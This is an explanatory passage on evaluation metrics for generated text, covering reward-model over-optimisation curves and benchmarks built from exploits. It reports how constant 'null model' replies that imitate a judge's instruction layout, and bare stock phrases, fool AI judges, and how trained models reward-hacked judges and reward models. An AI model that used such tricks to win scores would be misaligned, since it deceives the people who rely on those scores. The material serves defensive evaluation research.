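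The human ratings partly agreed with generative perplexity. Plaid and a model called ELF-M, both with low perplexity, ranked highest. But CoBit-M, which had the lowest perplexity of any trained model, ranked tenth of the thirteen sources. These rankings are rough, since each source appeared in fewer than 50 comparisons. The raters also placed real text third, perhaps because 35 words are too few to show whether a text makes sense.

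Four AI judges compared longer texts, including those from the four untrained generators. Three judges ranked every untrained generator below every trained model. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, picked no winner in 93% of comparisons, so its ranking was mostly noise.

Among the trained models, generative perplexity agreed closely with Nemotron, the most decisive judge (rank correlation 0.90). Including the untrained generators lowered the correlation to 0.46.

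One possible repair divides the perplexity by the exponential of the entropy, which measures how much the word at each position varies between samples. Periodic always writes the same word at the same position, so it gets no benefit. But Mirror's words vary widely between samples, and it beats every trained diffusion model under the repaired metric. Metrics that compare the whole collection of generated texts with real ones did better. On web text, the untrained generators scored at most 0.010 on MAUVE, which runs from 0 to 1, while the worst trained model scored 0.307.

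### Why two outputs are enough

*Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) proves that combining perplexity with word entropy fails for a general reason. Both metrics score each output separately and then average the scores. A generator can maximize one such metric by repeating its highest-scoring output, since an average can't exceed its highest value. The best possible trade-off between two such metrics never needs more than two different outputs.

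Suppose a benchmark scores each text for fluency and variety. It ranks generators by average fluency, but includes only those with an average variety of at least 5.

| Generator | Average fluency | Average variety |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes text A | 9 | 3 |
| Always writes text B | 6 | 6 |
| Writes A a third of the time and B otherwise | 7 | 5 |
| Writes a thousand different texts | 6.5 | 5 |

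The third generator does best, even though it outputs only two texts. A geometric proof shows why two are enough. Every possible text can be plotted as a point, with one score on each axis. A generator's average scores are a weighted mean of these points, so they lie within the shape formed by stretching a rubber band around all the points. The best trade-offs lie on the edge of this shape, which is made of straight lines between corners. Each corner is one text, so any point on the edge can be reached by mixing at most two texts. By the same reasoning, with a third score, at most three texts would be needed.

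A better judge doesn't help if it also scores texts one at a time. However, the result matters mainly for open-ended generation, where variety is part of the task. In translation, the result applies to each source sentence separately, and always giving the same good translation of a sentence is fine.

### Evaluating groups of outputs

Amin and colleagues propose GroupEval, in which an AI judge reads eight outputs from one generator together. It scores each output from 0 to 2 for readability, coherence, substance and freedom from degenerate text. The average total, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, is the quality score. The judge also sorts the usable outputs into groups with meaningfully different content, and a formula turns the groups into a diversity score:

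diversity = 10 × (V/n) × (−Σ p log p) / log n

Here n is the number of outputs, V is the number of usable ones, and p is the share of usable outputs in each group. Stories that differ only in their names belong to the same group. In these examples, each letter stands for a group and × for an unusable output.

| Eight outputs | Diversity |
|---|---|
| AAAAAAAA | 0 |
| AAAABBBB | 3.33 |
| ABCD×××× | 3.33 |
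| ABCDEFGH | 10 |

A generator with two texts can therefore never score above 3.33. The diffusion models in the study mostly scored between 6 and 9.

GroupEval changed which of two diffusion models scored better. DiDi-Instruct, the newer model, is designed to generate text in few steps, and its perplexity was 1.5 to 4.7 times lower than that of the older model, MDLM. But GroupEval gave MDLM the higher quality score in seven of eight comparisons, with a tie in the eighth, and the higher diversity score in all eight. The researchers noticed that DiDi-Instruct often repeated passages of sensible text, which would be easy for GPT-2 to predict.

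These comparisons used only 40 outputs per model in each setting, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people have not fully checked the judge's quality scores or groupings. Groups of eight are also too small to reliably expose a generator that repeats itself. One that chose at random from 50 fixed texts on different topics would produce eight different texts in more than half of its groups, and its average diversity score would be above 9. Larger groups would reveal the repetition, but they give the judge more to read.

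### Constant answers that win over AI judges

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed that AI judges of that time were vulnerable to constant answers, even though such judges read the input. The team built "null models", which give the same reply to every request, and entered them in three chatbot benchmarks with GPT-4 as the judge.

The first attempts were replies that contained only claims of being excellent. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares each reply with one from GPT-4, these won less than 1% of the time. The next attempt imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, which led the judge to treat part of the reply as a new comparison between two empty answers. It then exploited the judge's tendency to pick whichever answer came first. This reply won 76.8% of the time after the benchmark's correction for length.

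The researchers then used random search to find a string of characters to put in front of the reply. They assumed an attacker couldn't see the benchmarks' requests, so they ran the search on requests from a public dataset. The table compares the result with the best verified scores from real models at the time.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best real model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
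| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Two defences failed. The first was to keep the judge's exact instructions secret and publish only paraphrases. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, an attack developed on paraphrases still won 92.1% of the time under the official instructions. The second was to filter out replies that a language model scores as unusually improbable. The filter had to be loose enough to accept all of GPT-4's normal replies, and the imitation layout passed it.

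This attack exploits how the judge separates its instructions from the text it grades, and it reveals little about what makes the judge score an answer highly. The next weakness is more worrying because the replies contain no instructions or trickery.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered such an output when a training run collapsed. An AI judge compared a model's answers with reference answers and rewarded those that matched. The model learned to write only a short stock phrase that would normally introduce a solution, and the judge kept marking it correct.

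The researchers then tested ten trivial answers on five sets of reasoning questions. The answers were a single space, single punctuation marks and stock opening phrases in several languages. A judge should have rejected every one. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them.

| Judge | A single space, school maths | Average of all tests | Worst single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
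| Qwen2.5 72B | 89.0% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 14.8% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 17.2% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Ordinary meta-evaluation would not have revealed the problem. On normal answers, Qwen2.5 72B agreed with human graders almost as closely as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o.

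Removing the question from the judge's prompt, so that it saw only the answer and the reference, cut Qwen2.5 72B's average false acceptance rate on school maths from 87.6% to zero. A plausible explanation is that the judge had been solving the problem itself and comparing its own solution with the reference. On more general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs to see those questions to grade the answers.

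Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five was unreliable. It lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5 72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for the 7B model from 12.6% to 40.4%. Retraining a judge on examples of empty openings worked far better.

All of these judges are now old, so the rates in the table may be a poor guide to current models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI judges, still lists trivial answers among their weaknesses. The test is easy to rerun on whichever judge one plans to use.

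### Four checks to run first

These checks need only a test set and the metric. It makes sense to run them before any of the more expensive searches.

- Constant output. Give every input the same output and compare the average score with that of the weakest real system. It is worth trying many constants. With 100 inputs and their references, using each reference in turn as the output for all the inputs takes 10,000 scores.
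- Empty output. Submit nothing, then a single space, then a punctuation mark. Software sometimes handles these cases differently, so test each one separately.
- Copied input. Submit the source sentence as its own translation, or the question as its own answer. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) includes copying the source among its stress tests, and warns that people could use it to cheat. Leave out inputs for which copying is correct, such as a line that contains only a name.
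- Shuffled pairs. Give each input a good output that belongs to a different input, and keep the original reference if the metric uses one. For example, pair "Non parliamo italiano" with "The train leaves at nine". Then count how often the correct output scores higher than the shuffled one.

The shuffled pairs are especially useful because every output is well written, so the metric can't give it a low score for its style. A metric that ignores the input and the reference would score the correct output higher only about half the time, while a good metric should almost always score it higher. The outputs should be in the same language and of similar length, or the test becomes too easy.

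Shuffling changes nothing for generators that take no input. The equivalent check is to submit many copies of one good human text and see whether they score as well as a varied collection.

Failing any of these checks is strong evidence against a metric, but passing them all, or surviving an attack by a model trained to exploit the metric, is only weak evidence in its favour.

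## Measuring how much optimisation a metric withstands

Finding an exploit shows that a metric can fail, but not how much optimisation it takes. Developers who select or train with a metric need to know how far they can optimise it before the outputs stop improving. They can find out by optimising the metric in stages, having people rate the outputs from each stage, and plotting the score and the ratings against the amount of optimisation. Both usually rise at first, and over-optimisation begins where the ratings stop rising but the score continues to rise.

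### Plotting the curve

Best-of-n is the easiest method to plot because n controls the optimisation pressure. The researcher chooses several values of n, such as 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, finds the outputs that each would select, and shows them to raters who don't know which n produced them. For a generator trained against the metric, the researcher uses versions saved during training instead of values of n.

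It would be wasteful to generate new outputs for each n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead generated one large set per input and averaged over every possible subset of n outputs. Rank the N outputs in the set from the lowest score (1) to the highest (N). Then output i is the best of a random subset with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

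where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

For example, suppose a generator produces four translations of a sentence, and people rate them 60, 80, 70 and 50, listed from the highest metric score to the lowest. Best-of-2 keeps the translation with the higher metric score from each of the six possible pairs. It keeps the first translation in three pairs, the second in two and the third in one, so the average rating is (3 × 60 + 2 × 80 + 70)/6, or 68.3.

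| n | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 |
| 2 | 68.3 |
| 3 | 65.0 |
| 4 | 60.0 |

The metric's score rises with every increase in n, but quality peaks at n = 2.

A real curve averages over many inputs and needs a lot of ratings. If the difference in rating between two selected outputs for the same input has a standard deviation of 20 points, it takes about 180 inputs for an average difference of 3 points to be twice its standard error. The highest point on a noisy curve tends to be partly luck, so it is safer to choose n using half of the inputs and measure quality at that n using the other half.

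### Measuring the pressure

To compare best-of-n with other methods, researchers usually measure pressure as the KL divergence from the starting generator. If π₀ is the starting generator and π the optimised one, then

KL(π‖π₀) = average over outputs y from π of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If optimisation changes nothing, the KL divergence is 0. If optimisation makes a generator always produce an exploit that used to appear in one output in 500, the KL divergence is log 500, or 6.2 nats. Sampling outputs from a trained generator, computing the log-probability of each under the trained and original models, and averaging the difference gives an estimate of the divergence.

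For best-of-n there is a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the KL divergence, let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score lower than a given output. For an ordinary output, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 outputs must all score lower. The KL divergence is therefore the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n outputs, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

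The formula gives about 2.0 nats for n = 20 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Once n is large, doubling it adds only about 0.7 nats, so best-of-n requires a lot of compute long before it moves far from the starting generator.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. At most, best-of-n selects that output every time, which gives a KL divergence from the generator of log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula overestimates the divergence here because the generator keeps producing the same outputs.

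If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 1,000 and δ at one in a billion, the error is below 0.002 nats. Long chatbot answers usually meet this condition, but short translations may not. If a translation model gives a probability of 0.1 to the translation that scores highest, the true KL divergence levels off at log 10, or 2.3 nats, as n grows.

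Beirami and colleagues also prove a second upper bound that covers such cases. Let ε be the probability that the starting generator gives to the selected output. The bound is the average of

log( (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) / ε ).

This bound is about one nat too high when ε is tiny, but it correctly stays below 0.69 for the two-output generator. Both are upper bounds, so one can compute both and use the smaller.

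KL divergence is a poor way to compare different optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the outputs and to over-optimise them. This may be because training can change the outputs in ways that add to the KL divergence without affecting score or quality. When they plotted quality against the optimised score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although quality peaked higher with reinforcement learning.

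### When quality lags but never falls

Suppose score and quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. The best of 20 outputs then scores 1.87 standard deviations above average, and its quality is 0.93 standard deviations above average. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 3.24 and 1.62. In general, the gain in quality is ρ times the gain in score when each is in its own standard deviations. (In the first section's formula both are in the same units, which is why it has ρ².)

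Gao and colleagues prove that if a metric's score is normally distributed quality plus independent, normally distributed error, the score and quality curves diverge as soon as optimisation begins and the gap keeps growing, but quality never falls. If quality does fall on a real curve, something other than this kind of noise must be causing it.

The normal case also explains why researchers often plot their curves against the square root of the KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that K nats of optimisation can't raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by more than √(2K) standard deviations, whatever the method. The proof bounds the gain by K/t + t/2 for every positive t, which is smallest at t = √(2K). For K = 2.0 the limit is 2.0 standard deviations, and best-of-20 comes close to it at 1.87. The normal case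 is therefore almost a straight line on a square-root axis, which makes a bend in the quality curve easy to see.

### What makes quality fall

Even a rare exploit can make a metric fail under optimisation. Suppose the correlation is still 0.5 for ordinary outputs, but one output in 500 contains an exploit that always gets the top score, and people rate these outputs 3 standard deviations below average. The table compares the gain in quality with and without the exploit.

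| n | KL (nats) | Quality without the exploit | Quality with the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | +0.93 | +0.78 |
| 100 | 3.6 | +1.25 | +0.48 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | +1.62 | −2.38 |

With the exploit, quality peaks when n is about 25 to 30. A meta-evaluation with 200 ordinary outputs would have a 67% chance of containing no exploit, in which case both metrics would have the same correlation.

A second possible cause is heavy-tailed error, in which large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when a metric has such errors, a generator can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in quality.

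Suppose that the chance of a score above t is 1/t². Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million outputs. If the generator produces them 1% of the time instead, its average score rises by about 20, and its KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.08 nats. Scores above a million occur once in a trillion outputs. Producing these once in 100,000 outputs also raises the average by about 20, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. A KL penalty therefore offers little protection, because the generator can raise its average by the same amount with less divergence if it produces more extreme outputs less often.

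Selecting outputs by score has a similar problem. If the metric's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the selection threshold indefinitely returns the average quality of the selected outputs to that of ordinary outputs, because nearly every extreme score comes from an extreme error. If error and quality are independent but both have light tails, average quality can keep rising without limit.

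Heavy tails may not be the cause of the falls that researchers have observed. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens also looked roughly normal, but the larger model's scores for random strings were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for token strings with extreme scores. A chatbot that used the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would drift by 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. These results suggest light tails, although a stronger search might find higher-scoring strings.

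Many translation metrics have a fixed range, which rules out heavy tails in the strict sense. MetricX, for example, runs from −25 to 0, but this limit didn't prevent LLaMAX from learning to write in the wrong language.

Errors that are independent of quality, even heavy-tailed ones, can cancel the gain in quality but can't push quality below its starting level. Quality can fall below that level only if the outputs with the largest errors are also bad. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains the falls in earlier experiments. It also fits most of the exploits covered so far, such as the Chinese text that COMETKiwi accepted as Icelandic.

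Dependence between a metric's errors and the quality of outputs can make high scores misleading, even if the errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality. Suppose a metric scores very good and very bad outputs exactly but is noisy for those within one standard deviation of average quality. An extremely high score then almost always belongs to a middling output, because a large error is much more likely than extreme quality.

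Gao and colleagues attribute the falls mainly to outputs that differ from the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length after longer answers stop helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes such a case.

 

In a 2026 paper, a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained an apology. The chatbot in training learned the pattern and kept apologising until the training run collapsed.

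### Summaries that people rated

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) plotted an early curve with human judgements in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. They trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then trained several summarisers against it. The KL penalties varied in strength, so some summarisers moved much further from the starting model than others. Labellers compared the resulting summaries with those the posters had written.

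Labellers liked the summaries more after light optimisation. With heavier optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains but labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. One heavily optimised summary, of a post about wanting to take up gymnastics, was a rambling complaint full of misspellings and swear words.

When ROUGE, the word-overlap metric, was the optimisation target, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model. Comparing these peaks is more useful than comparing each metric's correlation with human ratings, because the peaks show how much optimising each metric can improve quality before further optimisation lowers it.

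### Fitted curves and their limits

Human judgements at many levels of optimisation pressure are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

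The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted its gain:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gain and β determines how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The gain peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, this is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

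For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n reaches its peak gain of 1.25 standard deviations at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 outputs per input. The gain would return to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion outputs per input. Best-of-n is therefore unlikely to take a developer very far past the peak of such a curve, but a long training run could.

The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000. Its predictions held up well in later tests up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which is good evidence for the formula within this setup.

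Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. Repeating the same data four times made no difference, while four times as much new data clearly helped.

A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it had much the same effect as stopping the training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

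The main limitation is that the gold model is itself a flawed metric. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows shortened versions of some of the answers that best-of-n selected.

| n | Selected answer | Optimised score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado is a swirling cloud of air | 0.90 | −0.34 |
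| 3,000 | A bore hole is a hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole lets water in and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model scored "pothole" higher than "sponge", the correct answer. Scores on a single question are noisier than the averages behind the curves. Still, if the gold model and the smaller models share a flaw, an answer that exploits it will look like a real improvement. Human ratings could then peak earlier than the gold score.

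### Do the curves hold for newer models?

Later experiments have found similar patterns with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods such as DPO, which train a generator directly on preference data without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

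Gao and colleagues' formula also implies that dividing the optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model trained for each, should increase the final gain by βd log k, provided that α and β stay the same. Going from one round to three would add 1.1βd, and going from three to six another 0.7βd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found a broadly similar pattern in simulations with a gold model. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvements began to level off after three.

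Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with newer open models to see how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the reward models under test are versions of Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n on 128 new requests with up to 8,192 answers each, or about 8 nats.

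Their theory predicts that the gain in quality can't exceed

σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The first limit is the one from the normal case. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data contain no information about any other answer, so optimisation can do no better than to find the best of those 2pM.

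In this theory, once K passes roughly log(pM), more optimisation can't help without more data, and the gain grows very slowly with data. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%.

The measured peaks fitted this pattern closely. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell the two logarithmic forms apart at that size. For the two larger models, √(log M) was more clearly the better fit. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the preference labels.

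These results suggest that diminishing returns from data also occur beyond the GPT-3 models that Gao and colleagues used. They are weaker evidence about where quality starts to fall, because the theory sets a ceiling on the gain but doesn't predict a fall below it, and the fitted curves describe only the height of the peak. The researchers also chose the best n on the same 128 requests that they used to measure the gain, which probably slightly overstates the peaks.

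The experiment only approximated reinforcement learning, by reweighting the 8,192 sampled answers, so it could not find exploits that the starting generator almost never produces. It also again used a model's score to measure quality. None of these newer experiments had people judge outputs at several levels of optimisation pressure, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

### Do benchmarks predict resistance to over-optimisation?

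Plotting a curve for every available reward model would take a lot of compute, so developers usually choose one by its accuracy on a benchmark. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. Most of their benchmark's 1,865 prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model has to give the good one the highest score. The prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas.

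The researchers used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance on these tasks. Most of the tasks have answers that a program can check, so this evidence doesn't depend on a gold model. But best-of-16 applies only about 1.8 nats of optimisation. In the invented example with one exploit in 500 outputs, only about 3% of selections at n = 16 would be exploits.

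The benchmark was a much weaker guide to the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same chatbot separately against 17 reward models. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Among reward models built from the same base as the chatbot and trained on similar prompts, the worst on the benchmark also gave poor results in training. But those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all raised the chatbot's average to roughly 60.

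Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave much worse results because their base model differed from the chatbot's, even when both came from the same family. Performance also fell when the reward model and the chatbot were trained on different prompts. Other benchmarks had the same problem, which suggests that a single ranking can't identify the best reward model for every chatbot.

Even these training results don't measure resistance to over-optimisation. For each reward model, the researchers reported results for the best version of the chatbot saved during training. This is a sensible way to measure how much a reward model can help, but it leaves out any decline after the peak. Two reward models could get the same result even if further training made one chatbot much worse and not the other.

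Some evidence suggests that more accurate metrics also withstand more optimisation when everything else is similar. Gao and colleagues compared reward models by their error on held-out preference data and by the gold score they achieved at n = 1,000. Models with similar errors reached roughly similar gold scores, whether a low error came from a larger model or from more data. The researchers call this weak evidence. All of their reward models had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model, so the result may not extend to a public leaderboard.

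Elsewhere this connection often does not hold. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models did not produce better chatbots. According to Malik and colleagues, that paper found that both a reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores for one request matter. A reward model that ranks answers correctly but gives them nearly identical scores may provide too weak a signal for training.

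Having a reward model reason before it scores doesn't reliably help it withstand optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment with reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. On validation tasks, these models consistently beat versions that gave only an answer, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, when researchers trained generators against them.

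A high benchmark rank doesn't rule out exploits. Skywork-V2-8B came first on RewardBench 2, yet Wang and colleagues found that it gave higher rewards to answers with subtly false details. Ordinary test answers may seldom contain such details, but a generator trained against the reward model could learn to add them. Using a benchmark to discard the weakest reward models still takes little effort. For the rest, developers need to plot the curve with the generator they plan to optimise, and extend it at least as far as they intend to optimise against the metric.

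## Building a human-rated benchmark from exploits

An exploit found by attacking one metric can also test others. A varied set of exploits, rated by people together with ordinary outputs, can serve as a benchmark for any metric. Ordinary meta-evaluation rarely includes exploits. However, the choice of items matters a great deal, since a metric can look bad on such a benchmark merely because the exploits were found by attacking it.

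### Maximum differentiation

The earliest clear version of this idea comes from vision research. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) compares computational models that predict what people perceive, such as the quality of an image. Researchers usually had people rate a fixed set of images and checked which model best matched the ratings. But even thousands of images are a tiny fraction of all possible images, so Wang and Simoncelli had a computer search for images on which two models disagree as much as possible.

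The search holds one model's score fixed and pushes the other's as high and as low as it can. This produces two images with the same score on the first model and very different scores on the second. People then pick the better image. If they find the choice easy, the first model fails to measure something important. The two models then swap roles, and the test is repeated.

Their simplest example uses two models of the contrast between a bright square and a darker background. One model is the difference in brightness, and the other is that difference divided by the background's brightness. Suppose brightness runs from 1 to 100 and the search starts from a background of 10 and a square of 20.

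| Model held fixed | Low-brightness image | High-brightness image | Scores on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference (10) | Background 1, square 11 | Background 90, square 100 | 10 and 0.11 |
| Ratio (1) | Background 1, square 2 | Background 50, square 100 | 1 and 50 |

If people see far more contrast in one top-row image than in the other, this is strong evidence against the difference model. If they see about equal contrast in the two bottom-row images, the attack has not exposed a weakness in the ratio model.

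Wang and Simoncelli then compared two real measures of image quality. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between the pixels of a distorted image and the original, while SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. They made 200 pairs from ten original images at ten noise levels, and five people judged each pair twice. With little noise, nobody could tell the images apart. With more noise, people found it much easier to choose between images with equal MSE than between images with equal SSIM, which made SSIM the better measure in this test.

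Earlier research had reached the same conclusion using 779 distorted images, each rated by 20 to 25 people, for a total of at least 15,000 ratings. The competition used 2,000 judgements. The competition was small, and one of its five participants was an author, but it suggests that choosing items well can greatly reduce the number of ratings needed.

The method can show that a model is wrong but not that it is right. The search may also stop before it finds the most damaging pair, so a pair that people can't tell apart is only weak evidence that the model is right.

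Text can't change smoothly the way an image can, so searching a fixed pool of outputs is easier. *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (2021), a review, lists this as an alternative to optimisation. It calls the fixed model the defender and the other the attacker. *Image Quality Assessment in the Modern Age* (2021) describes a version for groups of models that also works on discrete items, and calls it more efficient and controllable. Here is an invented pool of translations of "Il treno parte alle nove".

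| Translation | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| "The train leaves at nine" | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| "The train leaves at five" | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| "At nine the train departs" | 0.65 | 0.84 |

With A as the defender, the search picks the top two translations. Raters will clearly prefer the correct one, which counts against A. With B as the defender, the search picks the first and the last, allowing a small difference in score because scores are rarely identical. Raters should find these about equally good, which would not count against B.

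Maximum differentiation is a good way to choose between two metrics. But ten metrics give 90 combinations of attacker and defender, and each combination needs its own pairs of outputs. A general benchmark needs only one rating for each output, because the same rating can be used to test every metric.

### The procedure

1. Choose the inputs before running any search. They should resemble the text on which people will use the metric. Keep every input, including those for which the search finds nothing.
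2. Attack several metrics equally. The easiest way is to generate one pool of outputs per input and let each metric pick its favourite. A stronger search should get the same number of scores and the same limits on outputs for every metric. The metrics should be of different types.
3. Remove duplicates. A benchmark needs the hotel review that fooled BLEURT only once, for example. It also helps to limit how many items contain the same type of error, such as a wrong number.
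4. Add ordinary outputs and controls. A control is a good output that resembles an exploit in length and fluency.
5. Have people rate all the outputs blind, in random order, with the source and enough context.
6. Score every metric, including those that no one attacked.
7. Keep part of the benchmark hidden, with its own inputs, and replace it regularly.

In step 5, it is better to have people rate every output the search selected. Sending raters only the outputs that a held-out metric scored below the baseline would save money, since these are the most likely exploits. But that metric would then be right about every exploit the raters confirm, which would give it an unfair advantage over the other metrics.

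The controls also keep the benchmark fair by matching the exploits in length and fluency. Otherwise, if the exploits average 30 words and the good outputs 20, a program that just scores short outputs higher will look like an excellent metric. For the exploit "The Venetian train departs at nineteen", a suitable control is "The train will depart at nine", which also has six words and reads just as smoothly. One can test the controls with two trivial scorers, one that counts words and one that measures only fluency. If either can reliably distinguish exploits from controls, the controls aren't similar enough.

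A metric's score is how often it agrees with the raters on pairs of outputs for the same input, counting only pairs on which the raters have a clear preference. Ordinary pairs and pairs that contain an exploit should have separate scores.

Part of the benchmark is hidden because developers will train on whatever is public. If a new metric does much better on the public items than on the hidden ones, it has probably learned the public items specifically. Hidden items don't stay hidden for long if an outside company runs one of the AI judges, because the company receives every item its judge scores.

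### What 40 hours of rating can buy

Suppose a benchmark has 200 inputs with four outputs each: one ordinary output, two exploits from different metrics and one control. If two people rate each output and a rating takes 90 seconds, the total is

200 × 4 × 2 × 90 seconds = 144,000 seconds, or 40 hours.

With four metrics under attack, each supplies 100 of the 400 exploits (or attempted exploits, since raters may like some of them).

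This is enough to detect fairly large differences. Suppose a single rating has a standard deviation of 16 points out of 100, and the true gap between an exploit and its control has a standard deviation of 20 points across inputs. The average gap for one metric's 100 exploits then has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a gap of 5 or 6 points would be distinguishable from zero.

Using one rating per output and 400 inputs would take the same 40 hours and reduce the standard error to about 2.1 points. But with single ratings there is no way to measure how well the raters agree, or to confirm any particular exploit. A reasonable compromise is to get a second rating for a quarter of the outputs.

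Comparing metrics is harder. Four outputs give six pairs per input, or 1,200 in total. If a metric is right about 60% of them, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points if all the pairs are independent, and 3.5 if the metric gets the six pairs for each input either all right or all wrong. The actual error is somewhere in between, so a lead of two or three points could easily be due to chance. A hidden part with 50 inputs would reveal a large drop in performance but could not rank metrics that are close.

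The 90-second figure suits single sentences. If raters need five minutes to mark every error in a long paragraph, the same design takes 133 hours.

### Metric-selected translations at WMT

In 2022, WMT included translations selected by metrics in its human evaluation. The organisers sampled 256 translations of each source and used MBR decoding to choose one with BLEU, one with BLEURT and one with the 2020 version of COMET (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022, *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*). They deliberately did not use the strongest available translation model because they hoped to see new kinds of error. Professional translators or trained raters then marked errors under MQM. The table shows the average penalty, so lower is better.

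| Translations | English to German | English to Russian | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reference | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Best other system | 0.79 | 1.37 | 2.47 |
| MBR with BLEU | 0.96 | 1.85 | 3.00 |
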